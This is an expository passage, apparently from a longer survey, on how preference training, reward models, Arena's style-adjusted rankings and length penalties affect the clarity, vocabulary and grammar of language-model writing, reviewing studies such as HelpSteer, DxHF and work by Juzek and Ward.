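A reward model that chooses long answers as often as people do can still disagree with them about which long answers are better. The researchers also trained reward models on the examples for length, jargon and vagueness together. These models scored the longer version higher 45.2% of the time, down from 60.1% and much closer to the 33.7% of the time that people preferred it. Yet their disagreement with people about length fell by only 3.6 points. They favoured length less often, but they were still bad at distinguishing extra words that helped from those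 that didn't.

That isn't surprising, because every new example puts the added feature in the losing answer. None shows a long answer winning by explaining something the short one leaves out. The training can also overcorrect, as it may have done with lists, where the reward models already mostly agreed with people.

The repair is promising for jargon and vagueness because it takes few resources and does little harm to performance elsewhere. The reward models trained on all three features lost only about 0.9% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. The researchers call RewardBench a coarse measure of practical usefulness, and they didn't test whether a language model trained with the repaired scores writes more clearly. Comparisons of model-written texts give better evidence about how training affects vocabulary.

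### Confident mistakes

In the matched pairs, people saw the worse version of an answer beside a plainer version of the same answer. Raters usually compare answers that differ in many ways, which can lead them to mistake style for substance.

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers score 900 texts from 1 to 5 on whatever they thought mattered. The texts included news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. A second group marked the same texts for ten kinds of error, such as refusing a reasonable request, going off topic and getting facts wrong. The researchers left ease of understanding off the list because they considered it too subjective.

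In a regression of the overall score on each kind of error, refusals lowered the score most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the request had much less effect. This would make sense if raters rely on what they can see quickly. They can spot a refusal immediately but may have to leave the page to check a fact.

Raters also had trouble judging one quality at a time. To test attention, the researchers sometimes included an answer to an unrelated request. The crowdworkers correctly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it as less accurate, even though they had instructions to judge the facts independently of the request. The same could happen with a separate score for clarity, since an answer that annoys a rater for some other reason may also seem less clear.

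In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make models write in a cautious or an authoritative tone, or in simple or complex language. They checked 300 of the answers for errors and compared the results with the crowdworkers' judgements. The crowdworkers missed many factual errors, and missed more in assertive answers. They also reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer.

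Confident answers are often easier to read. Removing "may" and "in some cases" makes a sentence shorter and more direct, but it may also make the sentence false. A reader can then understand the answer easily and still come away with the wrong idea.

Overall quality scores correlated at 0.68 with assertiveness and 0.53 with complexity. Raters may have scored complex answers higher because those answers were better in other ways. The hidden instructions changed more than the vocabulary. The simple answers came from an instruction to write as if to a child, and the complex answers contained fewer factual errors by the researchers' own count. Raters also had no plain version of the complex answers to compare them with. This could explain why complexity correlated with quality here, even though people strongly disliked jargon in the matched pairs. Together, the two studies suggest that people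 like what often comes with difficult language more than they like the language itself.

The correlations don't show whether an assertive tone raises the score or whether good answers seem more assertive. Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same quality score. This is weak evidence that RLHF caused the difference, because the comparison covers only a few models and they differ in many other ways.

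### Adjusting public votes for style

Arena ranks models with the same Bradley–Terry formula that reward models use, but gives each model a single strength instead of scoring each answer. In 2024, the research group that ran the site tried to separate a model's strength from the style of its answers. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes a regression that adds four features to the formula:

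P(A wins) = sigmoid(strength of A − strength of B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

Each z is a difference between the two answers, in length or in the number of headings, lists or bold passages. Each γ is the weight of that feature, which the regression estimates from the votes along with the strengths. For length, z starts as

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

and the regression then puts it on a common scale with the others. Dividing by the total makes the difference proportional. Twenty extra tokens count for about 0.02 when the answers have 520 and 500 tokens, but for 0.33 when they have 40 and 20.

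Length had the largest weight, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. In an otherwise even contest, one extra unit of length on the common scale would raise an answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 56%. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the weight of lists rose to 0.111, so much of the apparent preference for lists arose because answers with lists tend to be longer.

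The adjustment moved Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. If a model writes longer answers because it explains its reasoning, and people vote for the explanation, the regression still attributes those votes to length. A fall in rank therefore doesn't show that a model had been winning with padding. LMSYS acknowledged this problem and said it hoped to run randomised trials.

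LMSYS's project later became the company LMArena (now Arena), which has kept and extended the method. Its *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes a version that also accounts for emoji and for how positive or negative an answer sounds. Length again had a weight of about 0.24, and all other features had weights between -0.05 and 0.05. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the adjusted ranking, while Claude 3.7 rose.

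Arena had already complained about the Llama model, saying in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Adjusting for style reduces the benefit of such customisation, but only for the features in the regression, so a model that wins votes with a confident tone or an impressive-sounding term keeps its advantage.

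Arena still adjusts for style this way, according to its *FAQ*. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* describes two more corrections from May 2026, for votes from ordinary chats that the site had turned into comparisons partway through. Voters in these chats favoured the answer on the left, and a model had an advantage if it came from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies. The regression now estimates both effects and removes them from the rankings. Scale AI, a data company that runs a similar site, also adjusts for how long an answer takes to load, according to its *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025).

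Since June 2026, Arena has also ranked agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools, using data on what users do, such as whether they download the resulting file, try again or express disapproval. Downloading a file doesn't prove that the user understood it, but having to ask again may be a sign that the answer didn't work.

### Making answers easier to compare

Some of the trouble with ratings may arise because two long answers are hard to compare. A rater has to remember the first while reading the second, find the passages that cover the same point and decide which differences matter. A rater who is tired or in a hurry can easily judge by length or tone instead.

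Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *DxHF*, designed a screen for comparing two answers. It splits each answer into short claims, each with a single piece of information, and shows the two lists side by side. Claims less relevant to the user's question appear fainter. Lines connect similar claims in the two answers, with a keyword for what they share, and pointing at a claim highlights its counterparts.

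The researchers tested the screen with 160 people recruited online, using conversations from a public Anthropic dataset. An answer counted as correct if it matched the choice recorded in the dataset. The new screen improved accuracy by 4.7% over reading the two full texts, and by 6.4% when people were unsure of their choice. A smaller test with 36 people suggested that fading the less relevant claims helped raters focus and that the lines made comparing easier.

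Raters took 18 seconds longer per comparison on average. For a dataset the size of OpenAI's summary comparisons, that would add about 325 hours of work, or just under $5,000 at the $15 an hour that Bharadwaj and colleagues paid. That seems affordable for a developer, though the accuracy gain of about 5% is modest. Accuracy here means agreement with earlier raters, who may have had the same weaknesses.

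The screen should be good at exposing padding. If the padded answer about the slow shop were split up, most of its claims would be general remarks about caching and would probably appear faint. Hardly anything would appear next to the manager's actual question.

But splitting an answer into claims also removes much of what makes an explanation clear. The clear answer about the shop works because each sentence leads to the next, but a tangled version could look just as good once both are split into claims. Shi and colleagues say their design is a poor fit for judging coherence, tone or style. A developer could still use it to compare what two answers contain, then show raters the full texts and ask which is easier to follow.

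## Text comparisons: how training changes a model's wording

Ratings and reward scores show which answers training is likely to encourage. To see how training changes wording, researchers give a base model and its instruct version the same task and compare the results, usually alongside text by people. They count words and constructions but don't test readers, so they can show that a text has more of the features that usually make reading hard, not that anyone failed to understand it.

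### A noun-heavy style

Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, started with about 12,000 texts written by people, including academic writing, news, fiction, blogs and film scripts. They took two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each text, gave a model the first passage and asked it for 500 more words in the same style, tone and diction. They compared the model's continuation with the writer's own. The six models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, and the base and instruct versions of two sizes of Llama 3.

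The researchers counted occurrences of 66 features that the linguist Douglas Biber had used to describe how kinds of writing differ. One is the nominalisation, a noun made from a verb or adjective, such as "development". Another is the present participial clause, which appears twice in GPT-4o's sentence "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows."

GPT-4o used participial clauses 5.3 times as often as people and nominalisations 2.1 times as often. The instruct versions of Llama had the same tendencies, while the base versions stayed much closer to human rates. Larger models were no better than smaller ones at matching human style. A program that sorted the texts by these features misclassified only 4.2% of the models' texts as human.

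Nominalisations can make a text harder to understand because they let the writer leave out who did what. In "Repeated submission of requests led to degradation of database performance", the reader has to work out what was submitting the requests. A clearer version is "The price service kept sending requests, which slowed the database". But GPT-4o used passives without an agent, such as "the request was sent", which also hide the actor, about half as often as people did.

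Reinhart and colleagues call the style "informationally dense", a linguistic term for grammar that packs a lot into noun phrases. Text can be dense in this sense without having much meaning per word. GPT-4o used "camaraderie" 162 times as often as people did, and used "tapestry" in 23% of its texts. Reinhart and colleagues suggest that such words may be a sign of grandiose but hollow summing up. A model can therefore combine dense grammar and padding in one sentence, which makes the sentence harder to read without telling the reader much.

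### Favourite words

Scientists started using "delve", "intricate" and "underscore" far more often after ChatGPT appeared. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, identified 21 such words in biomedical abstracts. When ChatGPT-3.5 wrote abstracts from short summaries, it also used each of these words more than people did.

Juzek and Ward then looked for a cause. The words were much rarer in scientific abstracts, news and Wikipedia than in ChatGPT's abstracts, so the raw training text was an unlikely source. Another theory was that the words came from raters' own varieties of English, such as Nigerian English, but Juzek and Ward didn't find them especially common in any variety they checked.

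They also measured how predictable the abstracts were to two versions of Llama 2. For the base model, ChatGPT's abstracts and the human originals were about equally predictable. For the chat version, which Meta had trained further with example answers and RLHF, ChatGPT's abstracts were more predictable than the originals. This suggests that something in the later training favors wording like ChatGPT's, although the test covered whole abstracts, not just the 21 words.

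A small rating experiment was inconclusive. Participants in India slightly preferred abstracts without the words to abstracts with them, but the difference could be due to chance. They did reject abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence more often than chance would explain, perhaps because they already associated the word with AI. Juzek and Ward also blamed their method, because they had made ChatGPT insert words where they didn't fit, which probably made those abstracts worse.

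In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) had the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.2 3B continue nearly 10,000 abstracts from 2020. They scored each word based on how much its use increased from the base model's text to the instruct model's. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51 uses per million words, and "underscore" from 4 to 125.

The instruct model then wrote hundreds of versions of the same abstracts from keywords. For each of 30 abstracts, the researchers picked one version with many high-scoring words and another of about the same length with few. They left out versions containing "delve" or other notorious words. Because developers often hire raters in poorer countries, the researchers recruited 90% of the 400 participants from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia.

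Participants chose the version with more of the high-scoring words 52.4% of the time. With 4,039 ratings, a difference this large is unlikely to arise by chance (p < 0.01), but it is too small to notice from reading a few of the choices. Training can still amplify it, just as it can amplify a mild preference for length. If a reward model learned this preference exactly and β was 0.04, the optimal language model would multiply the odds of producing the version with more of these words by about 11.

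Juzek and Ward discarded the data of almost half the participants, mostly for failing attention checks. In their earlier paper, they suggested that hurried raters may treat certain words as a sign of quality because words are quicker to judge than content. If so, the careful participants they kept may have a weaker preference for these words than many real raters do.

Few of these words are hard to understand. The instruct model used "firstly" about 50 times as often as the base model, but the word can help a reader follow a list. The two studies provide stronger evidence that a slight preference among raters could change a model's vocabulary than that the change confuses readers.

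### Scoring one word at a time

Picking out overused words by hand is slow and can introduce bias. *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts* (Juzek, Ming and Hernandez, 2026) replaces hand-picking with two scores. The researchers split each of 42,000 biomedical abstracts from 2012 to 2021 in half and had models write a new second half. They used a base and an instruct model from each of six families (Falcon, Gemma, Llama, Mistral, OLMo and Yi).

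The researchers took a window of 50 words or punctuation marks from each continuation, including the human one, and recorded which words appeared in it. This way, a text that repeats one word twenty times counts only once. The Lexical Alignment Score measures how much more often a model uses a word than people do:

LAS = share of the model's windows with the word − share of human windows with the word

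The instruct models' average score for "furthermore" is 0.077, which means the word appears in about eight more of every hundred windows from instruct models than from people.

The Triangulated Preference Shift measures how much of the overuse is missing from the base model. If H, B and I are the shares of human, base and instruct windows that contain the word, then

TPS = min(I − H, I − B) − max(0, B − H)

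Suppose a word appears in 10% of human windows, 12% of base windows and 20% of instruct windows. The instruct rate is 0.10 above the human rate and 0.08 above the base rate. The formula takes the smaller difference, 0.08, and subtracts the 0.02 by which the base rate exceeds the human rate, giving 0.06. If the base rate were 18%, the result would be 0.02 − 0.08 = −0.06.

"Furthermore" has a TPS of 0.075, so nearly all of its overuse appears after the base stage. Instruct models also overuse "suggest", by 0.093, but base models overuse it by 0.096, so later training can't be the main cause. Comparing only instruct models with people would not have shown this.

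Juzek and colleagues found that the instruct models' wording was closer to human wording than the base models' was in five of the six model families when they counted every kind of word, but the base models were closer in four families when they counted only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. Later training therefore seems to have made the models' use of grammatical words and punctuation more human, while often making the rest of their vocabulary less so. The comparison covered only the second halves of scientific abstracts, and the results may differ for other kinds of writing.

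### Which stage of training is responsible

Despite its name, the Triangulated Preference Shift (TPS) can't show whether raters' preferences caused a model to overuse a word. If the example answers that a model imitates before preference training are full of "furthermore", the instruct model will overuse the word even if raters are indifferent to it, and the TPS will be just as high. The examples can also carry over habits from other models. DeepSeek had models write most of the 800,000 examples it used to train R1.

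Juzek and Ward acknowledge that Llama's base and instruct versions differ in several ways, but they consider preference training the most plausible cause of the overused words because nobody has shown that imitation leads to them. This inference is reasonable, but it doesn't test the cause. Reinhart and colleagues are more cautious and say the cause can't be determined more precisely because companies don't publish how they train instruct models.

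To separate the effects of imitation and preference training, a researcher needs a copy of the model saved between the two stages. Singhal and colleagues had such copies for their study of length, so the increases they measured happened during RLHF. For vocabulary, the 52.4% result shows that people can have a preference that would produce the overuse, but not that Meta's raters had it.

Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, argues that RLHF isn't what makes models overuse features such as headings, semicolons and "delve into". He counted 24 such features and divided each model's rate by the rate in human-written text. Four pairs of base and instruct models showed no statistically significant difference, with p-values from 0.26 to 0.89. But the average ratio was higher for the instruct model in three of the four pairs, and in OLMo 1B it rose from 8 to 105. With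 only 24 features and a few very large values, such as those for headings, the test could easily miss a real change.

His alternative explanation is that people mostly ask assistants to explain things, and explanations contain more headings and lists than the average web page, so a model could use many of them without any bias from training. This could account for some of the formatting in assistants' answers. It is a weaker explanation for the results of the studies by Reinhart and Juzek, in which base and instruct models continued the same human texts.

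Mahapatra also found that the base version of Llama 3.1 8B used "delve into" about 178 times as often as his human texts did. The phrase is rare, so a few uses can produce a large ratio. Still, newer base models have probably learned from web pages written by older assistants, and if so, their wording no longer reflects only human writing.

*Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) examines the overuse of "not X" constructions, in which a writer denies one description to offer another. The paper calls RLHF the probable main cause but acknowledges that this is an inference, because it compares instruct models only with people.

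### Correct reasoning that is hard to read

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero without imitation or preference training, so the effects of the two cannot be confused. It started with a base model and rewarded only correct answers to problems in areas such as mathematics and coding, and putting the reasoning and the answer in the right places. The company's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

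However, its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. The base model had learned both languages, and a correct final answer earned the same reward whether the solution used one language or both.

For the later R1 model, DeepSeek first had the base model imitate a few thousand examples of conversational reasoning. It also added a reward for language consistency:

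language reward = words in the target language / all words in the reasoning

The reward is the share of words in the target language, so a text with 80 English words out of 100 receives 0.8 if the target is English. DeepSeek tested its effect on a smaller model with 7 billion parameters. The model increasingly mixed languages during training without the reward, but its consistency remained stable when the reward was used. Results in mathematics were about the same, and results in coding were slightly worse. DeepSeek accepted this loss because people found the consistent text more readable.

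The language-consistency reward lowered performance only slightly, but it discourages only the mixing of languages. "Slowdown root cause: stale-cache retry guard failure" would earn the full reward because it is entirely in English, even though it is hard to read. DeepSeek used examples to address other readability problems. When it collected reasoning for R1 to imitate, it threw out samples with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. For requests outside mathematics and coding, it asked for short paragraphs and a conversational tone.

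DeepSeek used preference scores in only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final round of training. With more steps, the helpfulness score could keep rising while performance on programming problems fell, a case of over-optimisation. Another DeepSeek model, rather than human raters, made the comparisons behind this score.

R1-Zero also shows that training on verifiable rewards doesn't necessarily make a model terse. Its responses grew longer throughout training because longer reasoning helped it find the right answer. They were hard to read because the reward didn't measure readability, which is a different problem from over-compression.

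### Hard constructions in recent assistants

By 2026, many people felt that assistants' prose had become harder to follow. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, looked for an explanation in constructions that psychologists associate with difficult reading. They studied 14 models. Nine were recent and powerful:

- Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5 from Anthropic
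- GPT-5.6 Luna, Terra and Sol from OpenAI
- the open models GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5

The other five were small open models: the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B, and the base, instruct and "Think" versions of Olmo 3 7B. Olmo Think is trained to reason before it answers.

The models wrote in three settings. In 120 casual chats, 12 models talked to a simulated user about topics such as getting a dog or learning the guitar. In 45 coding sessions, the nine recent models looked for bugs in real software projects and discussed them with a simulated owner. All 14 models also wrote persuasive essays, 980 in total, on topics that American school students had written about.

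The coding sessions are the closest to the shop manager's case. The simulated owner knew what the project was for but not how every part worked, and asked for plain explanations. The researchers analysed only the model's final reply to each message, which was meant for a person to read, and not its code or its notes between steps.

The table gives an example of each main feature from the models' replies, with a plainer way to put it.

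| Feature | Example | Plainer version |
|---|---|---|
| Object relative clause without "that" | "the job you hate" | the job that you hate |
| Noun used as a verb | "calendar it" | put it in your calendar |
| Lifeless subject with a verb that usually needs a living one | "this asymmetry bites" | this asymmetry causes a problem |
| Three or more nouns in a row | "horror movie soundtrack generator" | something that generates soundtracks for horror movies |
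| Long distance between related words | "A cat who can always get up and away is a much calmer cat" | A cat is much calmer if it can always get up and away |
| Pair of words missing from a large reference text | "verified red" | we checked that the test failed |

In an object relative clause, such as "the job I hate", the noun "job" is the object of the verb "hate". Readers generally find these clauses harder than ones like "the job that pays well", in which the noun is the subject. Leaving out "that" removes a signal that the clause has started.

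Unusual word pairs can be hard to understand. Claude Opus 5 used the phrase "verified red" four times in one conversation. Programmers call a failing test "red", so Opus 5 meant that its tests failed on the old code, as they should if they detect the bug. A project owner who doesn't know this usage has to guess what the phrase means.

The researchers also measured perplexity, which is higher when each word is harder to predict from the two before it. They adjusted the distances between related words for sentence length, because related words can be farther apart in a long sentence.

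### Comparing the same content in other words

A model might use rare word pairs simply because it is discussing something unusual. To allow for this, Clark and colleagues machine-translated each sentence into Japanese and back into English, which should change the wording but keep the meaning much the same. If a construction is less common after translation, the model could have said the same thing another way.

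In all three settings, text from almost all of the recent models had more rare word pairs and higher perplexity before round-trip translation than after it. Nouns used as verbs, inanimate subjects and object relative clauses without "that" were also mostly more common before translation. The original text had fewer object relative clauses with "that" than the translations, which suggests that the models often drop the optional word. In chat and coding, the original text also tended to have longer distances between related words and more stacked nouns.

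The differences were smaller in the essays. The researchers suggest that long conversations encourage compression, but the essays also differed in subject and style, which could also explain the result.

Translation tends to replace unusual phrases with common ones, and probably would with human writing too. So a drop in rare word pairs doesn't by itself show that a model writes strangely. The differences between models are better evidence, because every text went through the same process. The two Llama models and the Olmo base and instruct models changed least, while Olmo Think changed about as much as the recent large models.

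The effects were larger in the Olmo instruct model than in the base model, and larger still in Olmo Think. This fits the idea that training for reasoning makes prose harder to read, but the three models also differ in other ways, and a technical fault kept Olmo Think from receiving the same opening instructions as the others.

### Comparing models with people

Clark and colleagues also compared the models' text with human text, matching chats with film subtitles, coding sessions with Stack Exchange posts, and essays with 2,934 highly rated student essays. All nine recent models used more rare word pairs than the human text did, and more often gave inanimate subjects to verbs that usually need living ones. Most also put related words farther apart, stacked more nouns and, in conversation, used more object relative clauses without "that".

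The two findings that hold for all nine models come from the essays alone. The researchers didn't count lifeless subjects in the subtitles or the Stack Exchange posts, and they couldn't count rare word pairs there because they had used those texts to decide which pairs were rare. The student writers were in grades 6 to 12, roughly ages 11 to 18, and may use common words more often than a professional would. But their spelling mistakes would also create rare word pairs, and the models still had more rare pairs than the students did.

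The other human texts are also imperfect matches. Film characters speak in short lines and rarely explain subjects such as mortgages. A human adviser answering the same questions might well write longer, more complicated sentences than a screenwriter.

The features are also only proxies for difficulty. "The job you hate" counts as a hard construction, but few readers will struggle with it. An automated classifier decided which nouns to count as verbs, and its list includes ordinary cases such as "mirrors" and "masking". Evidence that distance between words slows readers down is mixed. The case for real difficulty is strongest when a reply combines several of these features with an unfamiliar subject, as replies about code often do.

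Newer models don't always score worse. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, in 19 of 21 comparisons, which covered seven measures in three settings. In eight of them, the 95% confidence intervals didn't overlap. This is weaker evidence than 19 independent results would be, because the measures partly reflect the same habits and each model had only ten chats and five coding sessions. Still, the consistent direction suggests that developers can reduce these constructions. The counts can't show what Anthropic changed, or whether readers understand Opus 5.5 better.

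### A penalty for length

Clark and colleagues suspect that the hard constructions come from pressure to save tokens. In their account, training on verifiable rewards reinforces correct answers whether or not they are easy to understand, and limited space for text encourages the model to be brief. They don't think ratings cause the compression, because Singhal and colleagues found that raters tend to reward longer answers.

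To see whether such pressure could have this effect, they trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to turn descriptions of events into sentences. Given "eat" as the event, "the cat" as the agent and "the fish" as the thing affected, a correct answer would be "The cat ate the fish." The reward was

reward = correctness × correct format − λ × number of tokens

Correctness and format are each 1 or 0, and λ is the penalty for each token. The program accepted either of two ways to express the same event. In three of the four constructions used for training, one way was a token shorter:

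- "gave his wife a gift" or "gave a gift to his wife"
- "the book the professor wrote" or "the book that the professor wrote"
- "knew the answer was wrong" or "knew that the answer was wrong"

The fourth construction, "picked up the book" or "picked the book up", was a control in which both versions had the same length.

The researchers tried four values of λ from 0 to 0.1. They ran each with β at 0.04 and with β at 0, which removes the penalty for moving away from the starting model, and repeated every combination three times. For two correct sentences that differ by Δ tokens, the optimum is

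log odds of the shorter = log odds at the start + λ × Δ / β

When λ is 0.1 and β is 0.04, saving one token adds 2.5 to the log-odds of the shorter version, which multiplies its odds by about 12. When λ is 0.01, the odds are multiplied by only about 1.3. If β is 0, the formula sets no limit on this effect, and even a tiny saving can eventually lead the model to choose the shorter version every time.

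With β at 0.04, the model used the short versions more often as the length penalty, λ, rose. With β at 0, every value of λ above zero led the model to leave out "that" more than 98% of the time in both constructions where the word was optional. But when λ and β were both 0, the three runs ranged from never using the short version to always using it.

Shorter wording is harder to read in some cases but not in others. "Gave his wife a gift" is at least as easy to read as "gave a gift to his wife". But "knew the answer was wrong" can briefly mislead a reader who takes "the answer" as the thing known, and adding "that" after "knew" prevents the mistake. People tend to include "that" when what follows is less predictable. A model that nearly always drops it saves a token but also leaves it out where it could help readers.

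The habit also spread to some constructions that weren't part of the training. The model became more likely to drop "that" after "sure" and "so", as in "was sure the door was locked". Of four constructions that didn't involve "that", only one shifted, from "the roof of the old house" towards "the old house's roof", and only with β at 0. The model kept its earlier balance between active and passive sentences and between "to" and "in order to". It already used "all the cookies" instead of "all of the cookies" almost every time.

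The experiment is a proof of concept that a length penalty can change a model's grammar without any instruction to write densely. It is much weaker evidence about commercial assistants, because the model was small, the task was artificial, and the experiment produced no phrases like "calendar it" or "verified red". Clark and colleagues couldn't observe how Anthropic, OpenAI or other developers trained their models, so they don't know whether a length penalty played any part.

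R1-Zero also complicates the explanation, because it wrote more as it got better at solving problems. Training on verifiable rewards would need a length penalty to make a model write less. If developers apply that penalty mainly to a model's private reasoning, the compressed style would also have to carry over into the replies that people read. The spread from one use of "that" to another makes this plausible, but going from private reasoning to replies is a much larger step.

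## Training experiments that score clarity separately

A developer can score clarity separately, rather than as part of one overall score, and then choose how much it counts. In the earlier example, with weights of 0.6 on apparent completeness and 0.4 on ease, training nearly eliminated the answer that was easy to read. Swapping the weights would nearly eliminate the answer that seemed more complete.

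Scoring clarity separately only helps if the score measures something close to clarity. Some researchers get the score from raters, who mark faults or fill in a scale, and others compute it from the text.

### Marking the faulty words

A rater who dislikes one sentence in a long answer can usually only reject the whole answer. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, asked raters to mark the faulty words and say what was wrong with them. The answers were about factual questions with more than one possible reading, and the raters also had passages containing the relevant facts. They looked for three kinds of error:

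- irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text
- facts that were wrong or that the passages didn't support
- missing information

The first kind comes closest to a lack of clarity, but it doesn't cover jargon or over-compression. It also doesn't distinguish a clear but off-topic remark from a sentence nobody can follow.

Two raters rarely agreed on exactly where an error began and ended. They agreed reasonably well on whether a given stretch of text contained one, so the researchers used fixed units. One reward model judged the relevance of each part of a sentence between commas or semicolons, a second judged the facts in each sentence, and a third judged the completeness of the whole answer. The language model then learned from

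reward = 0.3 × relevance + 0.5 × facts + 0.3 × completeness

minus the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. Each part of a sentence earns +1 for relevance if the reward model finds no error and −1 if it finds one, and each sentence earns +1 or −1 for its facts in the same way.

Wu and colleagues illustrate this with the question of whether water boils faster at high altitudes. The first sentence of the answer is a false statement that it takes longer, and the second is a true statement that water boils at a lower temperature there. Both sentences receive 0.3 for relevance, but the first receives −0.5 for factual accuracy and the second receives 0.5. An ordinary reward model would give the whole answer one score, such as −0.35, and the language model would have to learn from many such scores which sentence lowered it.

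The detailed feedback took no longer to collect than the comparisons. Marking the errors in one answer took about six minutes, and so did comparing four answers to the same question.

The researchers started with T5-large, a small model they had trained to imitate 1,000 human answers. They trained one copy with the three rewards and another with ordinary RLHF, using preferences from the same group of raters. Ordinary RLHF reduced factual errors but produced more irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text than the starting model had. Training with the three rewards avoided this increase and reduced factual errors further, though it made answers little more focused than the starting model's.

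Raters compared the two trained models on 200 questions. They preferred the one with separate rewards 30.5% of the time and the other 24.5%, and rated the rest as ties. A difference that small could be due to chance. The raters judged quality and marked errors, but nobody checked what they had learned from the answers.

A second experiment gives cleaner evidence that locating a fault helps. The model had to continue a sentence without toxic language, and the same automatic scorer rated the text either once at the end or after every sentence. The average of the worst toxicity scores was 0.081 with sentence-by-sentence scoring and 0.130 with a single score.

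### Changing the weights

Wu and colleagues also trained the model with three different weights on relevance and left the other two weights alone.

| Weight on relevance | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length of answer | 75 | 99 | 110 |
| Parts of sentences scored as relevant | 64% | 51% | 43% |
| Sentences scored as factual | 76% | 82% | 86% |
| Completeness score | −0.23 | 0.14 | 0.24 |

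Halving the weight on the relevance reward made answers about 46% longer. They were more complete and more often correct, but contained more text that the reward model scored as irrelevant. With no relevance reward, the model copied long stretches of the passages into its answers. Removing the factual reward instead made the model answer directly, ignore the passages and make things up.

These scores come from the same reward models that trained the language model, so they partly show that it learned to write answers those reward models score highly. The researchers also read 30 sets of answers, and 24 followed the pattern in the table.

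So separate scores let a developer adjust how the model writes, but favouring brevity and focus made its output less accurate. According to the researchers, the relevance reward discourages the model from drawing on the passages, which makes errors more likely.

The relevance model was also the least reliable component of the system in one respect. It judged about 70% of the parts correctly, and all 20 mistakes in a sample involved background information, which some raters had accepted as useful and others had marked as irrelevant. Such information is hard for any measure of clarity to judge, since a sentence explaining what a cache does is essential for the shop manager but unnecessary for a programmer.

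### Five ratings for every answer

NVIDIA took a simpler approach in *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023). Around 200 people in the United States rated about 37,000 answers from one of the company's models, giving each answer separate scores from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

The guidelines divide clarity between two of these scales. A coherent answer is understandable and doesn't contradict or repeat itself. A simple answer uses words and sentences that children can understand, while a complex one uses the language of experts. An answer full of specialist terms can therefore get top marks for coherence from a rater who knows the terms.

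The researchers included complexity as a scale partly because people tend to trust experts more. They measured it with the Flesch–Kincaid formula and counted a higher school grade level as better. When they tested their model, they asked it for the maximum on every scale, including complexity and verbosity.

Their training method, SteerLM, differs from RLHF. One model learns to predict the five ratings and labels a large collection of existing answers with them. The language model then learns to imitate each answer when given the request and the answer's ratings, so that users can later ask for the ratings they want. Asking for more verbosity lengthened the average answer from 422 to 1,125 characters, but asking for more complexity raised the reading level only from grade 8.5 to 9.1.

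The complexity scale mixes difficult wording with difficult content, as one pair of answers shows. When asked what gravity is, the model gave a low-complexity answer about a force that pulls things together, keeps the planets in orbit and causes the tides. The high-complexity answer, which mentioned the curvature of spacetime, used harder words but also made a different claim. A developer who lowers the complexity setting may therefore get either a simpler explanation of the same content or simpler content.

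To test what each type of rating contributed, the researchers left them out of training one at a time. They measured coherence by perplexity, which is how unpredictable the answers were to another language model. Leaving out the coherence ratings raised perplexity only from 2.88 to 2.97. Leaving out the helpfulness, correctness or verbosity ratings raised it more, and verbosity had the largest effect, raising it to 3.72. The coherence ratings apparently did little to make the text predictable. Predictability is also a doubtful measure of clarity, because the stock phrases in padding are very predictable.

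Twelve volunteers with a background in computing or a related field also ranked answers from three models by helpfulness. They preferred the SteerLM model to Llama 2 Chat in 57.5% of comparisons, but the study did not test how well they understood the answers.

### How much coherence counts

The team made a second dataset, described in *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), with stronger models and more careful ratings. At least three people scored each of about 21,000 answers, and the researchers excluded roughly half of the ratings they collected. They later combined the predicted ratings into one reward. The table compares the two datasets and gives each scale's weight in that reward. For agreement between raters, 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

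| | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | – | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 | – | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Agreement between raters, HelpSteer2 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| Weight in the combined reward | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |

Raters agreed much less about coherence than about correctness. Before the researchers clarified the guidelines and removed unreliable raters, agreement on coherence was only 0.17. It was low partly because most answers scored near the top, averaging 3.64 out of 4, and this kind of agreement measure falls when nearly all the ratings are alike. Wang and colleagues concluded that coherence was no longer a challenge for stronger models. Two years later, Clark, Martin and Mahowald tried to explain why text from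 still stronger models was so hard to understand. Such a problem is hard to detect on a scale where almost every answer scores 3 or 4.

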